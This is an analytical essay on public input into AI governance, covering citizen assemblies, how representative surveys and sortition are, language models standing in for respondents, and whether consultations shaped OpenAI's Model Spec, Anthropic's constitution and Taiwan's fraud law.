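We can't tell from CIVISTI or the openness workshop whether citizens look further ahead than officials do, or how far ahead they would look if nobody gave them a date. CIVISTI's visions reached to about 2050, and a few went further, but the organisers had chosen the horizon. The expert reports in the comparison included one about the global economy in 2030 and one about Europe's regions in 2050. Participants in the openness workshop looked ten years ahead because they had been told to.

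AI appears often in the visions, but mainly as a helper. "ICT, automation and artificial intelligence" was among CIVISTI's seven most discussed topics, although this label also covers two sheep farmers, one in Crete and one in Norway, consulting each other through online translation. The 19 visions from Austria and Belgium include virtual teachers, household robots and a translator worn on the wrist. Judging by their published summaries, none includes a machine that outperforms people in general or pursues its own aims.

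Like the citizens, the experts in Rosa and colleagues' comparison said little about AI that improves itself beyond human understanding, so the omission doesn't count against citizens in particular. The word "singularity", which usually refers to the point where AI does this, is a keyword of only one of the 20 topics. That topic had the least weight, and almost all of it came from a single expert text. The reports date from 2012 to 2017, when most institutions didn't treat such AI as a subject for policy, but AI is also a tool that people deliberately develop and govern in the 2026 paper on openness.

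Most visions of a future with very capable AI have come from people who were already thinking about it. Tegmark's twelve scenarios include AI systems that rule, protect or replace humanity, and Amodei imagined in a 2024 essay that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. Neither author is a typical expert, so the useful contrast may be between people who have thought about such AI and people who haven't, whatever their jobs.

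Organisers could close some of this gap by stating the premise. They might tell a group that by 2040 AI can do any job better and more cheaply than a person, and ask its members to describe an ordinary Tuesday. Participants would then have to decide how people get money, what children learn and who can switch the machines off. But the premise could settle a question that some participants want to reopen, which is whether anyone should build such AI. Half the groups could instead describe a 2040 in which humanity decided against building it, and explain how people kept to that decision.

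### Borrowed images

Sceptics suspect that people who describe the future are mostly repeating what they have seen in films and news stories. The Austrian group asked for "beaming", which *Star Trek* had made famous long before. Schneiders and colleagues have a similar worry about AI, because they think the mainstream media often present it as leading to either doom or utopia. They began their public workshops with a short introduction to AI that included good and bad examples, and admit that, as researchers from a computer science department, they could not choose the examples objectively.

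Their own materials may have reinforced the two extremes. The story that participants completed began with someone waking up to find that something either "extraordinary" or "awful" had happened with the AI agent. A participant who thought the agent would be mildly useful and occasionally annoying would have had to ignore the opening. Magazine cuttings were also an odd choice if the aim was to get away from the media's images.

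A wish can be real even when the image used to express it is borrowed. The summary of the Austrians' vision says they wanted less pollution, less wasted time and faster delivery of organs to transplant patients. A health ministry can work on getting organs to hospitals faster even though it can't fund beaming. The objection has more force when a borrowed image limits what the group considers. People who picture AI as a robot butler because that image is familiar may never consider who built the butler or what happens to human cleaners.

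Organisers can also offer less familiar images. Smith and colleagues cite work in which Black young people on Chicago's South Side imagined technological utopias and dystopias using a toolkit based on Afrofuturism, a tradition of art and fiction about Black futures. This is still prompting, but if groups with very different prompts kept asking for the same things, such as time with their families or company for the dying, it would be hard to attribute those wishes to the films they had watched.

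## Who is represented

CIVISTI collected visions from about 25 people in each of seven countries. Whether 25 Hungarians can represent Hungary depends on what "represent" means, and people use the word in three ways. A group may *resemble* a population, with the same kinds of people and opinions in the same proportions. It may *contain the range* of the population's views, whatever the proportions. Or the population may have *authorised* it to speak on its behalf.

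A process can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two.

| | Resembles the public | Contains the range of views | Has the public's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty people who match the country's main opinions on AI | Roughly | No, if small minorities have no member | No |
| A hearing with one advocate for each of 20 positions on AI | No | Yes | No |
| An elected parliament in which every party wants faster AI development | No | No | Yes |

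*The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) points out that an election gets its legitimacy from everyone's right to vote, and a town hall from everyone's right to attend. Almost nobody can attend a mini-public, so its supporters usually justify it by saying that its members resemble the wider public.

### What chance does to forty people

Forty is the median size of the mini-publics in a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Suppose organisers could draw 40 people at random and all of them came. If half the public holds some view, the share of members who hold it has a margin of error of

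1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.155

or about 15 percentage points either way. About 95% of such assemblies would have between 14 and 26 members with that view, so an evenly split country could look firmly for or against. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who first proposed the idea of a mini-public, had in mind perhaps a thousand people, which would cut the margin to 3 points.

An assembly may include nobody from a small minority. If 5% of the public holds a view, the chance that no member of a 40-person assembly holds it is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. In another 27% of assemblies, exactly one member holds it and has to argue for it alone. With 29 members, the number KNKX counted in Snohomish County, the chance that the view is missing rises to 23%. Members can't weigh an argument that nobody makes, so a missing view may matter more in an assembly than an inaccurate percentage.

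Quotas prevent extreme results, such as an assembly with only three women, but they can't make a small group resemble the public in detail. Spada and Peixoto imagine quotas for five age groups, five income groups, five education levels, five regions and two genders. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so an assembly would need 1,250 members to include even one person from each. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) reports an EU-funded project's concern that an assembly can look diverse and still miss people who face several disadvantages at once, such as disabled migrants on low incomes.

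Chance also affects the discussion, since the result depends partly on who happened to take part. Spada and Peixoto compare a single assembly to a medical trial with only one treated group. They propose recruiting one large sample, dividing it at random into many assemblies and combining the results. Combining them is fairly easy when every group ranks the same options, as in a deliberative poll, but hard when each group writes its own proposals.

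### Who accepts the invitation

Most people decline invitations to take part. Among 343 mini-publics in the OECD database that reported an acceptance rate, the median was 4%, and nine in ten had a rate below 11%. The Swiss assembly on AI was typical, with 177 people willing to join from 7,000 addresses, or 2.5%.

These rates are hard to compare because organisers count acceptance differently. Organisers of a 2017 British assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the lottery. The acceptance rate was therefore 55% if acceptance means expressing interest, or 23% if it means agreeing to enter the lottery.

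Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots has the same problem. Chang and colleagues report that 9.4% of the 16,344 people YouGov interviewed took part. This understates their willingness, because the organisers kept 1,502 interested people as a control group instead of inviting them. About a third of those interviewed were interested, and 39% of those invited came, so perhaps 13% would have taken part if the organisers had invited everyone who was interested. The rate for the whole public would probably be much lower, because everyone interviewed had already joined YouGov's panel and answered a questionnaire.

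A low acceptance rate matters only if people's reasons for refusing are related to their opinions. Research cited by Spada and Peixoto found that some people who turned down mini-publics disliked public meetings or had no time, while others felt alienated from politics or doubted that the event would change anything. According to *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, people with lower social status, less spare time and weaker political interest are less likely to attend assemblies. People who stay away for these reasons may well have different views on AI from those who attend.

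### Why quotas don't repair self-selection

Suppose the public divides evenly into AI enthusiasts and sceptics, and enthusiasts accept invitations twice as often. Older people also accept twice as often as younger people. Organisers invite 10,000 people, 2,500 in each combination of age and opinion.

| | Enthusiasts who accept | Sceptics who accept | Enthusiasts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 4% of 2,500 = 100 | 2% of 2,500 = 50 | 67% |
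| 45 and over | 8% of 2,500 = 200 | 4% of 2,500 = 100 | 67% |

An age quota of 20 members from each row would correct the shortage of younger people. But both rows are two-thirds enthusiasts, so the assembly would have about 27 enthusiasts and 13 sceptics. Quotas for sex, region or education would fail in the same way if enthusiasts were twice as willing within every group. A larger assembly wouldn't help either, because its share of enthusiasts would only get closer to 67%, which is the wrong figure.

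The two-to-one ratio is invented, and the real bias could even be in the opposite direction. Hillary Moralez joined the Snohomish assembly hoping to stop the county's use of AI, and the organisers of the Belgian panel reportedly thought its members too critical. Evidence from the 2023 Meta forum suggests a bias towards enthusiasts. About 60% of its American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum began, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. That was probably well above the share of all Americans who had used one.

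Too high a share of chatbot users in the forum could have changed the results, because American users were about 20 points more favourable to humanlike chatbots than non-users. If the share was 30 points too high, that alone would have raised support by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. Chang and colleagues describe the results as generalisable to each country's population, but the weighting covered traits such as age, gender and education, not chatbot use.

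*Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone) compares the demographics of participants recruited to that forum in successive waves, and how often they spoke, interrupted and voted. If people who were hard to recruit differ from those who came at once, people who never came probably differ even more. The comparison can suggest the direction of a bias but not its size, because everyone in it eventually took part.

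*The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025), a study of an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality, uses a better design. It compares the assembly's members with volunteers who were not selected and with a sample of the population. The gap between the unselected volunteers and the population measures self-selection, and the gap between the members and those volunteers measures the effect of taking part. An AI assembly could make the same comparisons by including a few questions about AI on its reply form and in a good national survey.

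If the two sets of answers differed, organisers could add a quota for attitudes to AI. In the example above, this would restore the even split between enthusiasts and sceptics. It would not correct for differences within each camp, and sceptics who give up four weekends to discuss AI may differ from those who throw the letter away. Bechtold and Gangl (2024), in *Representative personalities*, note that it is hard to set quotas for traits such as personality, and suggest wording invitations so that people who are nervous about speaking feel welcome. Making attendance compulsory may not solve the problem either, since Spada and Peixoto observe that American juries often have too many white, older and educated members even though service is mandatory.

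### Does an 80% vote make up for a skewed assembly?

Many guides to citizens' assemblies advise requiring about 80% support for a recommendation, and defenders argue that this leaves room for error. The argument is stronger than it may look. Setting chance aside, if the public is evenly split but enthusiasts accept invitations twice as often as sceptics, the assembly will have two enthusiasts for every sceptic. A proposal then needs the support of at least 40% of the sceptics to reach 80%, even if every enthusiast votes for it, which means at least 70% of the public would support it. Enthusiasts would have to accept invitations four times as often as sceptics for a proposal to pass with the support of only half the public.

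The rule doesn't give the same protection to proposals that fail, so self-selection casts more doubt on what such an assembly leaves out than on what it adopts. If every sceptic and 60% of the enthusiasts support a limit on AI, so do 80% of the public but only 73% of the assembly. In Snohomish, a proposal that AI should not replace a whole county department failed with 79% support, so even a slight surplus of enthusiasts could have made it fail.

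### Lotteries that treat volunteers fairly

Organisers also have to decide which volunteers to pick, and quotas can make the selection unfair. Suppose 20 people volunteer for two seats, which must go to one woman and one man, one of them young and the other old. The volunteers are nine young women, nine old men, one old woman and one young man. There are 81 valid pairs of a young woman and an old man, but just one of an old woman and a young man. If a computer picks one of these 82 pairs at random, the old woman has about a 1.2% chance of being chosen, compared with 11% for each young woman.

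A fairer lottery would give the rare pair a 10% chance of selection and divide the other 90% equally among the rest. Each of the 20 volunteers would then have exactly a 10% chance. In real assemblies the number of possible panels is far too large to list, so Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, developed an algorithm called LEXIMIN that finds such a lottery in steps:

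1. It starts with a few panels that meet all the quotas.
2. It works out how likely each panel should be in order to give the least likely volunteer the best possible chance. It then does the same for the second least likely volunteer, and so on.
3. It looks for another valid panel that would make the chances fairer, and repeats the calculation with that panel included.
4. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel at random using the chances it has found.

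In one assembly, 404 people volunteered for 40 seats, so an equal chance for everyone would have been 9.9%. An earlier algorithm gave some volunteers at most a 0.11% chance, which practically excluded them. The newer algorithm, LEXIMIN, gave everyone at least 4.7%. LEXIMIN can't always make chances equal, because it has to meet quotas. If a quota reserves half the seats for people without a degree and only a fifth of the volunteers lack one, those volunteers must have better odds than the rest.

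LEXIMIN is fair to volunteers, but people who turned down the invitation have no chance of selection. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) aims to give everyone in the population a nearly equal chance. Its algorithm uses public survey data to estimate how likely each volunteer was to accept, and favours those from groups that rarely accept. A volunteer from a group that accepts half as often needs roughly twice the chance of selection. This corrects for the traits in the data, but would correct for enthusiasm about AI only if organisers measured it among the people they invited and in the population.

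Unequal chances of selection can also arise before anyone receives a letter. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) studies the approach of German organisers, who first choose municipalities and then invite residents. Lists of residents or voters often leave out immigrants and homeless people.

Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, concedes that a lottery of this kind isn't statistically perfect but argues that it produces a more diverse group than any other way of recruiting. That is probably true compared with an open meeting, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that the group's conclusions are the public's.

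### Replacing people who drop out

A panel that meets every quota when it is drawn by lottery may no longer meet them when the assembly begins, often months later, because some members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often than others.

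Organisers usually keep alternates ready, but they have to choose them before they know who will leave. Some choose alternates in the same proportions as the panel, which can go wrong when some groups are more likely to leave than others. For instance, if a panel has 10 young members who each have a 20% chance of leaving and 30 older ones who each have a 5% chance, the organisers should expect to lose two young members and one or two older ones. Four alternates in the same proportions as the panel would include only one young person.

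Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate many possible sets of dropouts, and choose the alternates who best restore the quotas on average. In tests on data from real assemblies, this kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual methods did and needed fewer alternates. But it matches people on the characteristics the quotas cover, so a young renter who leaves because she can't find childcare may be replaced by one who has it, and the two may want different things from AI.

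### What a margin of error covers

A survey of thousands of people has little of the sampling error found in a group of 40, but a larger sample doesn't reduce self-selection bias. How serious that bias is likely to be depends on how the pollster found its respondents. Probability panels recruit people at random, usually from a list of addresses, so researchers know roughly how likely each person was to be invited. People join opt-in panels on their own initiative, often to earn small rewards.

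The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults from a probability panel, with a margin of error of 3.48 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.7 points. The survey's margin is larger because answers from underrepresented groups are weighted more heavily, which gives a few people a large influence on the result. The design effect, which measures this loss of precision, is 1.67, so the 1,320 answers are about as precise as 1,320 / 1.67 ≈ 790 answers from a simple random sample.

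Anthropic reports a margin of error of only 0.6 points for the Public Record, its survey of 51,993 Americans from YouGov's opt-in panel. That margin covers only chance variation, and it assumes that panel members, after weighting, are just like other people of the same age, sex, education, race and state. If people who join online panels were five points more hopeful about AI than otherwise similar people, even a sample of 52,000 would overstate the public's hopefulness by about five points. The survey reached only people who are online and then weighted them to stand for all residents, though Anthropic calls it nationally representative.

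Probability panels have a milder version of the same weakness, because many of the people they invite refuse to join. The stated margin of error doesn't include the resulting error either. But researchers can study who refused because these panels start from a random selection, while an opt-in panel has no list of the people who never considered joining.

The two kinds of panel agree on some of the main findings about AI. In Annenberg's survey from early 2026, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. Medicine was the only one of the 13 areas covered by Annenberg's two surveys that year where optimists outnumbered pessimists. In the summer survey, 58% expected AI to harm jobs. Curing disease was also the most common hope in Anthropic's survey, and job loss the most common fear, so the use of an opt-in panel probably had little effect on those results.

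### Which public to ask

The choice of population can change a survey's results, even when the sample represents that population perfectly. In Anthropic's survey of the general public, 70% of people who don't use AI were worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. A company that asks only its users would miss much of that worry. Users may be the right people to ask about a chatbot's memory settings, but the chatbot may also remember things about friends who never agreed to use it.

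Citizens are the natural group to consult on a national law, because they authorise the government that will pass it. But a country that hosts AI companies makes decisions that affect many people outside its borders, and some of its own residents can't vote.

The all-affected principle might favour asking workers who have lost their jobs to AI. A randomly selected assembly would include very few of them. If they made up 2% of adults, 45% of 40-member assemblies would have none. Organisers could hold a separate assembly for them, as the EU-funded project described by CORDIS is doing for people in insecure housing across Europe. Such a group can explain what losing work is like in far more detail than a national sample could. However, its proposals would reflect only the views of displaced workers, and the taxpayers who would have to fund those proposals might disagree.

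Anyone surveying the whole world has to decide how much each country counts. Pew, an American research centre, interviews about 1,000 people per country, so Singapore has about as many respondents as India. Counting every person equally would give India more than 200 times as many. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, prefer to count people equally, but mention that a survey about governing AI might reasonably give more weight to countries with more power over AI. That would suit a negotiation between governments, but it would give the least weight to people who already have the least influence.

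Future people have perhaps the largest stake, but organisers can't select them by lottery. The residents of Yahaba who planned as if they were living in 2060 still had the knowledge and tastes of 2015. Nobody can check whether such stand-ins resemble the people they speak for, and people not yet born can't authorise them. At most, organisers can widen the range of arguments by asking someone to speak for later generations.

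### Measuring resemblance to the world

The Global Dialogues, with about 1,000 people per round from Prolific, show how difficult a world sample is. In the eighth round, on jobs and income, 67% of participants were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project grades each round with the Global Representativeness Index, which compares a sample with population figures from the United Nations and Pew. As Collective Intelligence Project's *Methodology* explains, the calculation has four steps:

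1. Divide people into groups, such as Indian women aged 26 to 35.
2. Find each group's share of the sample, *p*, and its share of the population, *q*.
3. Add up the differences between *p* and *q*, ignoring minus signs, and halve the total.
4. Subtract the result from 1.

In symbols, the index is 1 − ½ Σ|*p* − *q*|. With only two age groups, and a round figure of 40% for the share of the world's adults who are under 35, the eighth round would look like this:

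| | Sample | World | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 67% | 40% | 0.27 |
| 35 and over | 33% | 60% | 0.27 |

The index would be 1 − ½ × (0.27 + 0.27) = 0.73, meaning that 27% of the sample would have to move from the younger group to the older one to match the world. Halving the total avoids counting each misplaced person twice, as a surplus in one group and a shortage in the other.

The Collective Intelligence Project bases its scores for the eighth round on 904 respondents, fewer than the 1,041 in its main results. The scores fall steeply as the groups become more specific.

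| What the index compares | Score, eighth round |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.998 |
| Continent | 0.856 |
| Age | 0.699 |
| Urban or rural | 0.636 |
| Country | 0.581 |
| Country, gender and age combined | 0.296 |

The last score is low partly because 1,000 people can't fill 2,699 groups in the right proportions. Even an ideal sample of that size would score only about 0.79. But 0.296 is well under half of that, and it is the lowest published score for any round.

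Researchers can weight the answers to correct the imbalance, but this makes the estimates less precise. Hadfield and Konya calculate that an average round, once weighted by country, gender and age, is only as precise as a survey of about 189 well-distributed respondents. The eighth round's main finding was that 52% preferred guaranteed jobs and 39% a guaranteed income. With 189 respondents, the margin of error on that 13-point lead would also be about 13 points. The finding is more credible than this margin implies, because jobs led in every region with a substantial sample. But the title *What the World Wants from AI Wealth* is broader than the survey can support, as the Collective Intelligence Project partly concedes when it says that the dialogue is not a nationally representative poll.

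A bigger sample doesn't necessarily resemble the world more closely. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic study, interviews nearly 58,000 people per round, but in only about 40 countries. It scores 0.195 on the combined measure, compared with 0.342 for the Global Dialogues. Yet after weighting, its sample is equivalent to about 5,700 respondents, 30 times as many as the Global Dialogues. Hadfield and Konya therefore recommend publishing both the score and the equivalent number of respondents. To its credit, the project publishes its own surveys' poor scores.

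A more basic limit of the index is that it measures who people are, not what they think, so a sample could score a perfect 1 and consist entirely of people who like AI. In the eighth round, 98% of participants encountered AI at least weekly. In Annenberg's summer survey, 21% of US adults had not used or interacted with AI in the past month, even though most of the leading AI companies are based in the US. The questions differ, but participants in the Global Dialogues seem to be much more familiar with AI than the world is, and weighting by country, gender and age would not fix that.

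### Can language models stand in for people?

Some researchers hope to avoid recruitment by asking a language model to answer as a particular person would. They could then simulate sceptics who might decline a real invitation, or a thousand farmers at very little cost.

The most impressive simulations are based on real people. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave a model the transcripts and had it answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own when they answered again two weeks later. Researchers could use this method to ask many more questions without tiring anyone, but it can't make the sample more representative, since people who refuse to be interviewed are missing from the simulation too.

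A model given only someone's demographic traits has much less information to work from. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models' answers sometimes reflected how outsiders imagine a group rather than how its members describe themselves, and they varied less than people's answers did. Newer models may well do better. The reduced variety is a particular problem for public input on AI, because a simulated assembly could get the average opinion right but leave out unusual views that a real one might include.

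Opinions about AI also change quickly. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between Annenberg's two 2026 surveys. The rise was just as large among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, so it wasn't due to new respondents. A model trained on text from the winter would have missed it. The model could search the news for more recent polls, but then it would be relying on real respondents.

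Simulated respondents are still useful for finding confusing questions in a draft survey, or for guessing which objections a briefing has overlooked. To test whether they can also predict what real people will say, the Collective Intelligence Project could publish a model's predictions before each Global Dialogue and compare them with the results. Even accurate predictions over many rounds would only show that the model can reproduce the answers of people who take online surveys. To find out whether it can predict other people's answers, researchers would need to interview people who normally refuse to take part, in villages as well as cities.

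## Whether the results can and should guide decisions

A survey could represent the whole world perfectly and still give nobody a reason to do one thing rather than another. To guide a decision, a result has to meet four conditions:

1. It rules something out, so that at least one option open to a decision-maker is incompatible with it.
2. It ranks aims that conflict, so that the decision-maker knows which one to sacrifice.
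3. It names someone who is able to act on it.
4. It arrives before that person has to decide.

The table applies these conditions to a hope from Anthropic's survey, a forced choice from the eighth Global Dialogue and a proposal from the Swiss assembly.

| | Rules something out | Ranks aims | Names someone | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should cure diseases (a top-three hope for 48%) | No | No | No | Yes |
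| Guaranteed jobs rather than a guaranteed income (52% to 39%) | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Tax or levy AI providers that cause lasting job losses | Yes | Partly | Yes | Probably |

The hope doesn't guide a choice because people with opposite plans can appeal to it. A company can cite it to support building more powerful general AI quickly, and a critic to support building narrow tools for drug research instead. It would begin to guide a choice if people added, for example, that they would accept slower chatbots so that medical researchers could have the computing power.

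The preference for jobs would help a government that had to choose between exactly those two societies, but a finance minister is more likely to be choosing between a small pilot scheme and a tax credit. The sample also covers 64 countries, and no government makes decisions for all of them.

The Swiss levy comes closest. With a levy, which the Swiss authorities could introduce, workers and taxpayers would not bear the whole cost of lost jobs. It would put support for displaced workers ahead of the providers' profits, but members didn't say whether they would still want it if it made AI more expensive for hospitals.

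These conditions only test whether a result is useful. Ten lobbyists could write a demand that met all four.

### Agreement is not influence

Uptake is harder to establish than usefulness. It requires showing that a result led a decision-maker to do something it would not otherwise have done. A policy that matches what participants wanted doesn't show this, because the decision-maker might have adopted it anyway.

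Meta's forums illustrate the difficulty. Participants in 2023 supported chatbots that use past conversations if people know about it and can delete them. In January 2025 Meta announced that its assistant would remember details from people's chats, and that people could delete these memories. This was close to what participants had supported, but the forum may not have been the reason, since OpenAI had begun testing a similar feature with similar controls in ChatGPT almost a year earlier. Meta's assistant could also save details without being asked, whereas participants in the 2024 forum had wanted to choose what an agent remembers.

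The forums may still have influenced decisions that outsiders can't see. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore praises their scale but urges Mark Zuckerberg to replace "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" with a standing institution. A simpler reform would be for Meta to deposit its product plans with an outside body before a forum. That body would publish them a year later alongside what the company did, so that outsiders could see any influence.

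### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has given a fuller account of how it handled public input. Its Model Spec is a document that defines how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries helped to test the Spec:

1. OpenAI wrote prompts on sensitive subjects and generated four possible responses to each.
2. Participants ranked the responses to between 5 and 20 prompts, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer.
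3. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec.
4. Where the model and the participants disagreed, researchers or another model drafted changes to the Spec.
5. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to make.

Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with the Spec. But the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might have ranked the responses much as people do regardless of the Spec. Researchers could check by having the model rank the responses again without the Spec, or with some of its rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original result would be weak evidence that people agree with the Spec.

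Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises three of OpenAI's decisions, and the version of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) released in October shows the resulting text.

| Subject | OpenAI's decision | The Spec in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clarify that the rule allows it | Allowed whatever the topic, politician or party |
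| Political content tailored to particular people | Refuse, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale | Still barred |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Defer until OpenAI has worked out safeguards | Still restricted |

The survey did lead OpenAI to edit the Spec's text on political content, and the versions before and after are both published, but the edit was small. The old wording already allowed "general persuasive political content", so a user could probably have got a speech in favour of a candidate. The October version includes an example in which the assistant criticises "conversion therapy". This may be a response to the disagreement over pseudoscience, but the example doesn't mention the survey. On erotica, OpenAI had been exploring a "grown-up mode" since users and developers asked for one after the first Spec in 2024, so the survey mostly confirmed what the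 company already knew.

OpenAI may have been right to reject the proposal to allow tailored political content. Someone who ranks one persuasive letter above another has no reason to think about what would happen if campaigns sent millions of them. OpenAI itself notes that participants judged each case in isolation and didn't weigh trade-offs, so it collected preferences rather than the considered judgements it needed. It could have put the proposal to a deliberative forum, with a briefing on mass persuasion, to find out whether participants still wanted it.

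#### Who set the agenda

OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which disagreements became proposals and which proposals to accept. It also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher up the Spec's hierarchy. This is reasonable, since a rule against helping people build biological weapons shouldn't depend on a survey, but it means public input has the least effect on the rules that override all the others.

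The choice of prompts limited the results even more. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 of the study's criteria, covering 986 prompts, in *CoVal*. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants wanted the chatbot to cite real trials, present both sides and take the effect on work seriously. OpenAI therefore learned how people want a chatbot to discuss a basic income, but not whether they want a basic income.

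The criteria have some practical value. When Hitzig and colleagues used them to score new pairs of responses, people preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI can use the scores to see where a model differs from what participants wanted. But Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants and not OpenAI, so the company hasn't committed to closing any gap.

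OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. Clarifying a rule about political speeches falls far short of that aim. Landemore advised an earlier OpenAI programme, which funded ten teams in 2023 to prototype methods of public input, and writes that it never came close to what the company's reach could support. OpenAI did publish its data and its refusals, which lets critics compare the aim with the results.

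### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's 2023 project with the Collective Intelligence Project had a modest effect on a product that people used. The company reported in March 2024 that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This is good evidence of uptake, because the public's version of the constitution had emphasized disability more than the version by Anthropic's staff.

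Anthropic doesn't seem to have continued the experiment with its current constitution, published in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but not from the public. Anthropic had interviewed its users only a month earlier, which left little time to use their answers. The answers would also have been hard to turn into principles, because knowing that people want more free time doesn't help a chatbot decide what to do when honesty and kindness conflict.

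### Taiwan's law on online fraud

The strongest case that a public process about AI influenced a law comes from Taiwan. By early 2024, social media there carried many fraudulent advertisements, including fake videos of celebrities recommending investments. In March the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected 447 people for a day of online discussion about fraud and the integrity of information. Large majorities supported requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and to share liability for losses caused by fraudulent ones.

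In July 2024 Taiwan's parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. It requires large advertising platforms to verify and disclose advertisers' identities, and a platform that fails in its duties can be liable, along with the fraudster, for victims' losses. The assembly's results met all four conditions. They ruled out anonymous advertising, put protection from fraud above convenience for advertisers, went to a ministry that could help write a bill, and arrived about four months before the vote.

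It is less clear how much the assembly changed. Taiwan had already adopted similar rules for investment advertisements in 2023, and fraud was unpopular with voters of every party, so parliament might well have extended those rules anyway. The assembly may have helped the ministry answer the objection that verification would restrict free speech. Audrey Tang, digital minister at the time, has said that fake celebrity advertisements later fell by more than 90%. That would be evidence that the law worked, but not that the assembly led to it. Comparing the ministry's drafts from before and after March would help show whether the assembly influenced the law.

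### What happened to France's 149 climate proposals

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is a useful comparison, although it wasn't about AI, because it made enough proposals to count. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery worked out how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

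The convention made 149 proposals, and Macron rejected three of them immediately. By the following March, according to the French news site Reporterre, the government had taken up 10% of the proposals unchanged and 37% in a weaker form, and had dropped 53%. Members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had used their work.

Such counts depend on how much a proposal can be weakened and still be considered adopted. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where the train took under four hours. Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes. A government could list this as a success even if a member of the convention would list it as a failure. Counts also give a minor rule about labels the same weight as a major one about renovating houses.

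Even so, the French record is much better than OpenAI's or Meta's, and the promise probably helped. Macron still dropped proposals, but the promise made him explain why. The emissions target also helped, because members could ask whether the surviving measures would reach 40%. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, cites the French convention as an example of turning a long-term target into concrete policies. AI assemblies have no comparable numerical target, because there is no unit for measuring "human control".

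### Participation as cover, and as a shortcut

Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), warn of "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and worry that companies will present work or consultation as justice. OpenAI's study fits this description uncomfortably well, because participants wrote thousands of criteria that the company can use to evaluate its models, and the clearest change they got in return was one clarified rule. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* reports a similar warning from Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam, who give online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore as examples.

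However, refusing to consult the public would not give it more power. Consultation can hide who makes the decisions only if people mistake it for control. Sponsors can prevent that mistake by announcing in advance which decisions the public can influence and by promising to respond to every recommendation by a fixed date. Outsiders could evaluate such efforts using the Democracy Levels, a framework from *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024).

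Another response is to give participants real authority. Democracy Without Borders describes a proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas for a citizens' assembly, with members from around the world, that would replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board.

That would make the assembly hard to dismiss as symbolic, but it is open to an objection from the political philosopher Cristina Lafont. *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) argues that a mini-public resembles the people only until it starts to deliberate. If its members then change their minds, everyone else has to accept conclusions they don't share, for reasons they haven't heard. Lafont thinks that citizens who defer blindly like this no longer govern themselves. For example, American participants in the 2023 forum turned against the hidden use of past conversations, but most other Americans never heard the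 arguments.

Supporters of mini-publics can answer that people already defer to elected politicians, who also know things that voters don't. But voters can remove a politician from office, which they can't do to an assembly that has already disbanded. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related criticism of research that centres on random selection and deliberation. It recommends studying the enduring publics that shape collective behaviour, and how AI might change them.

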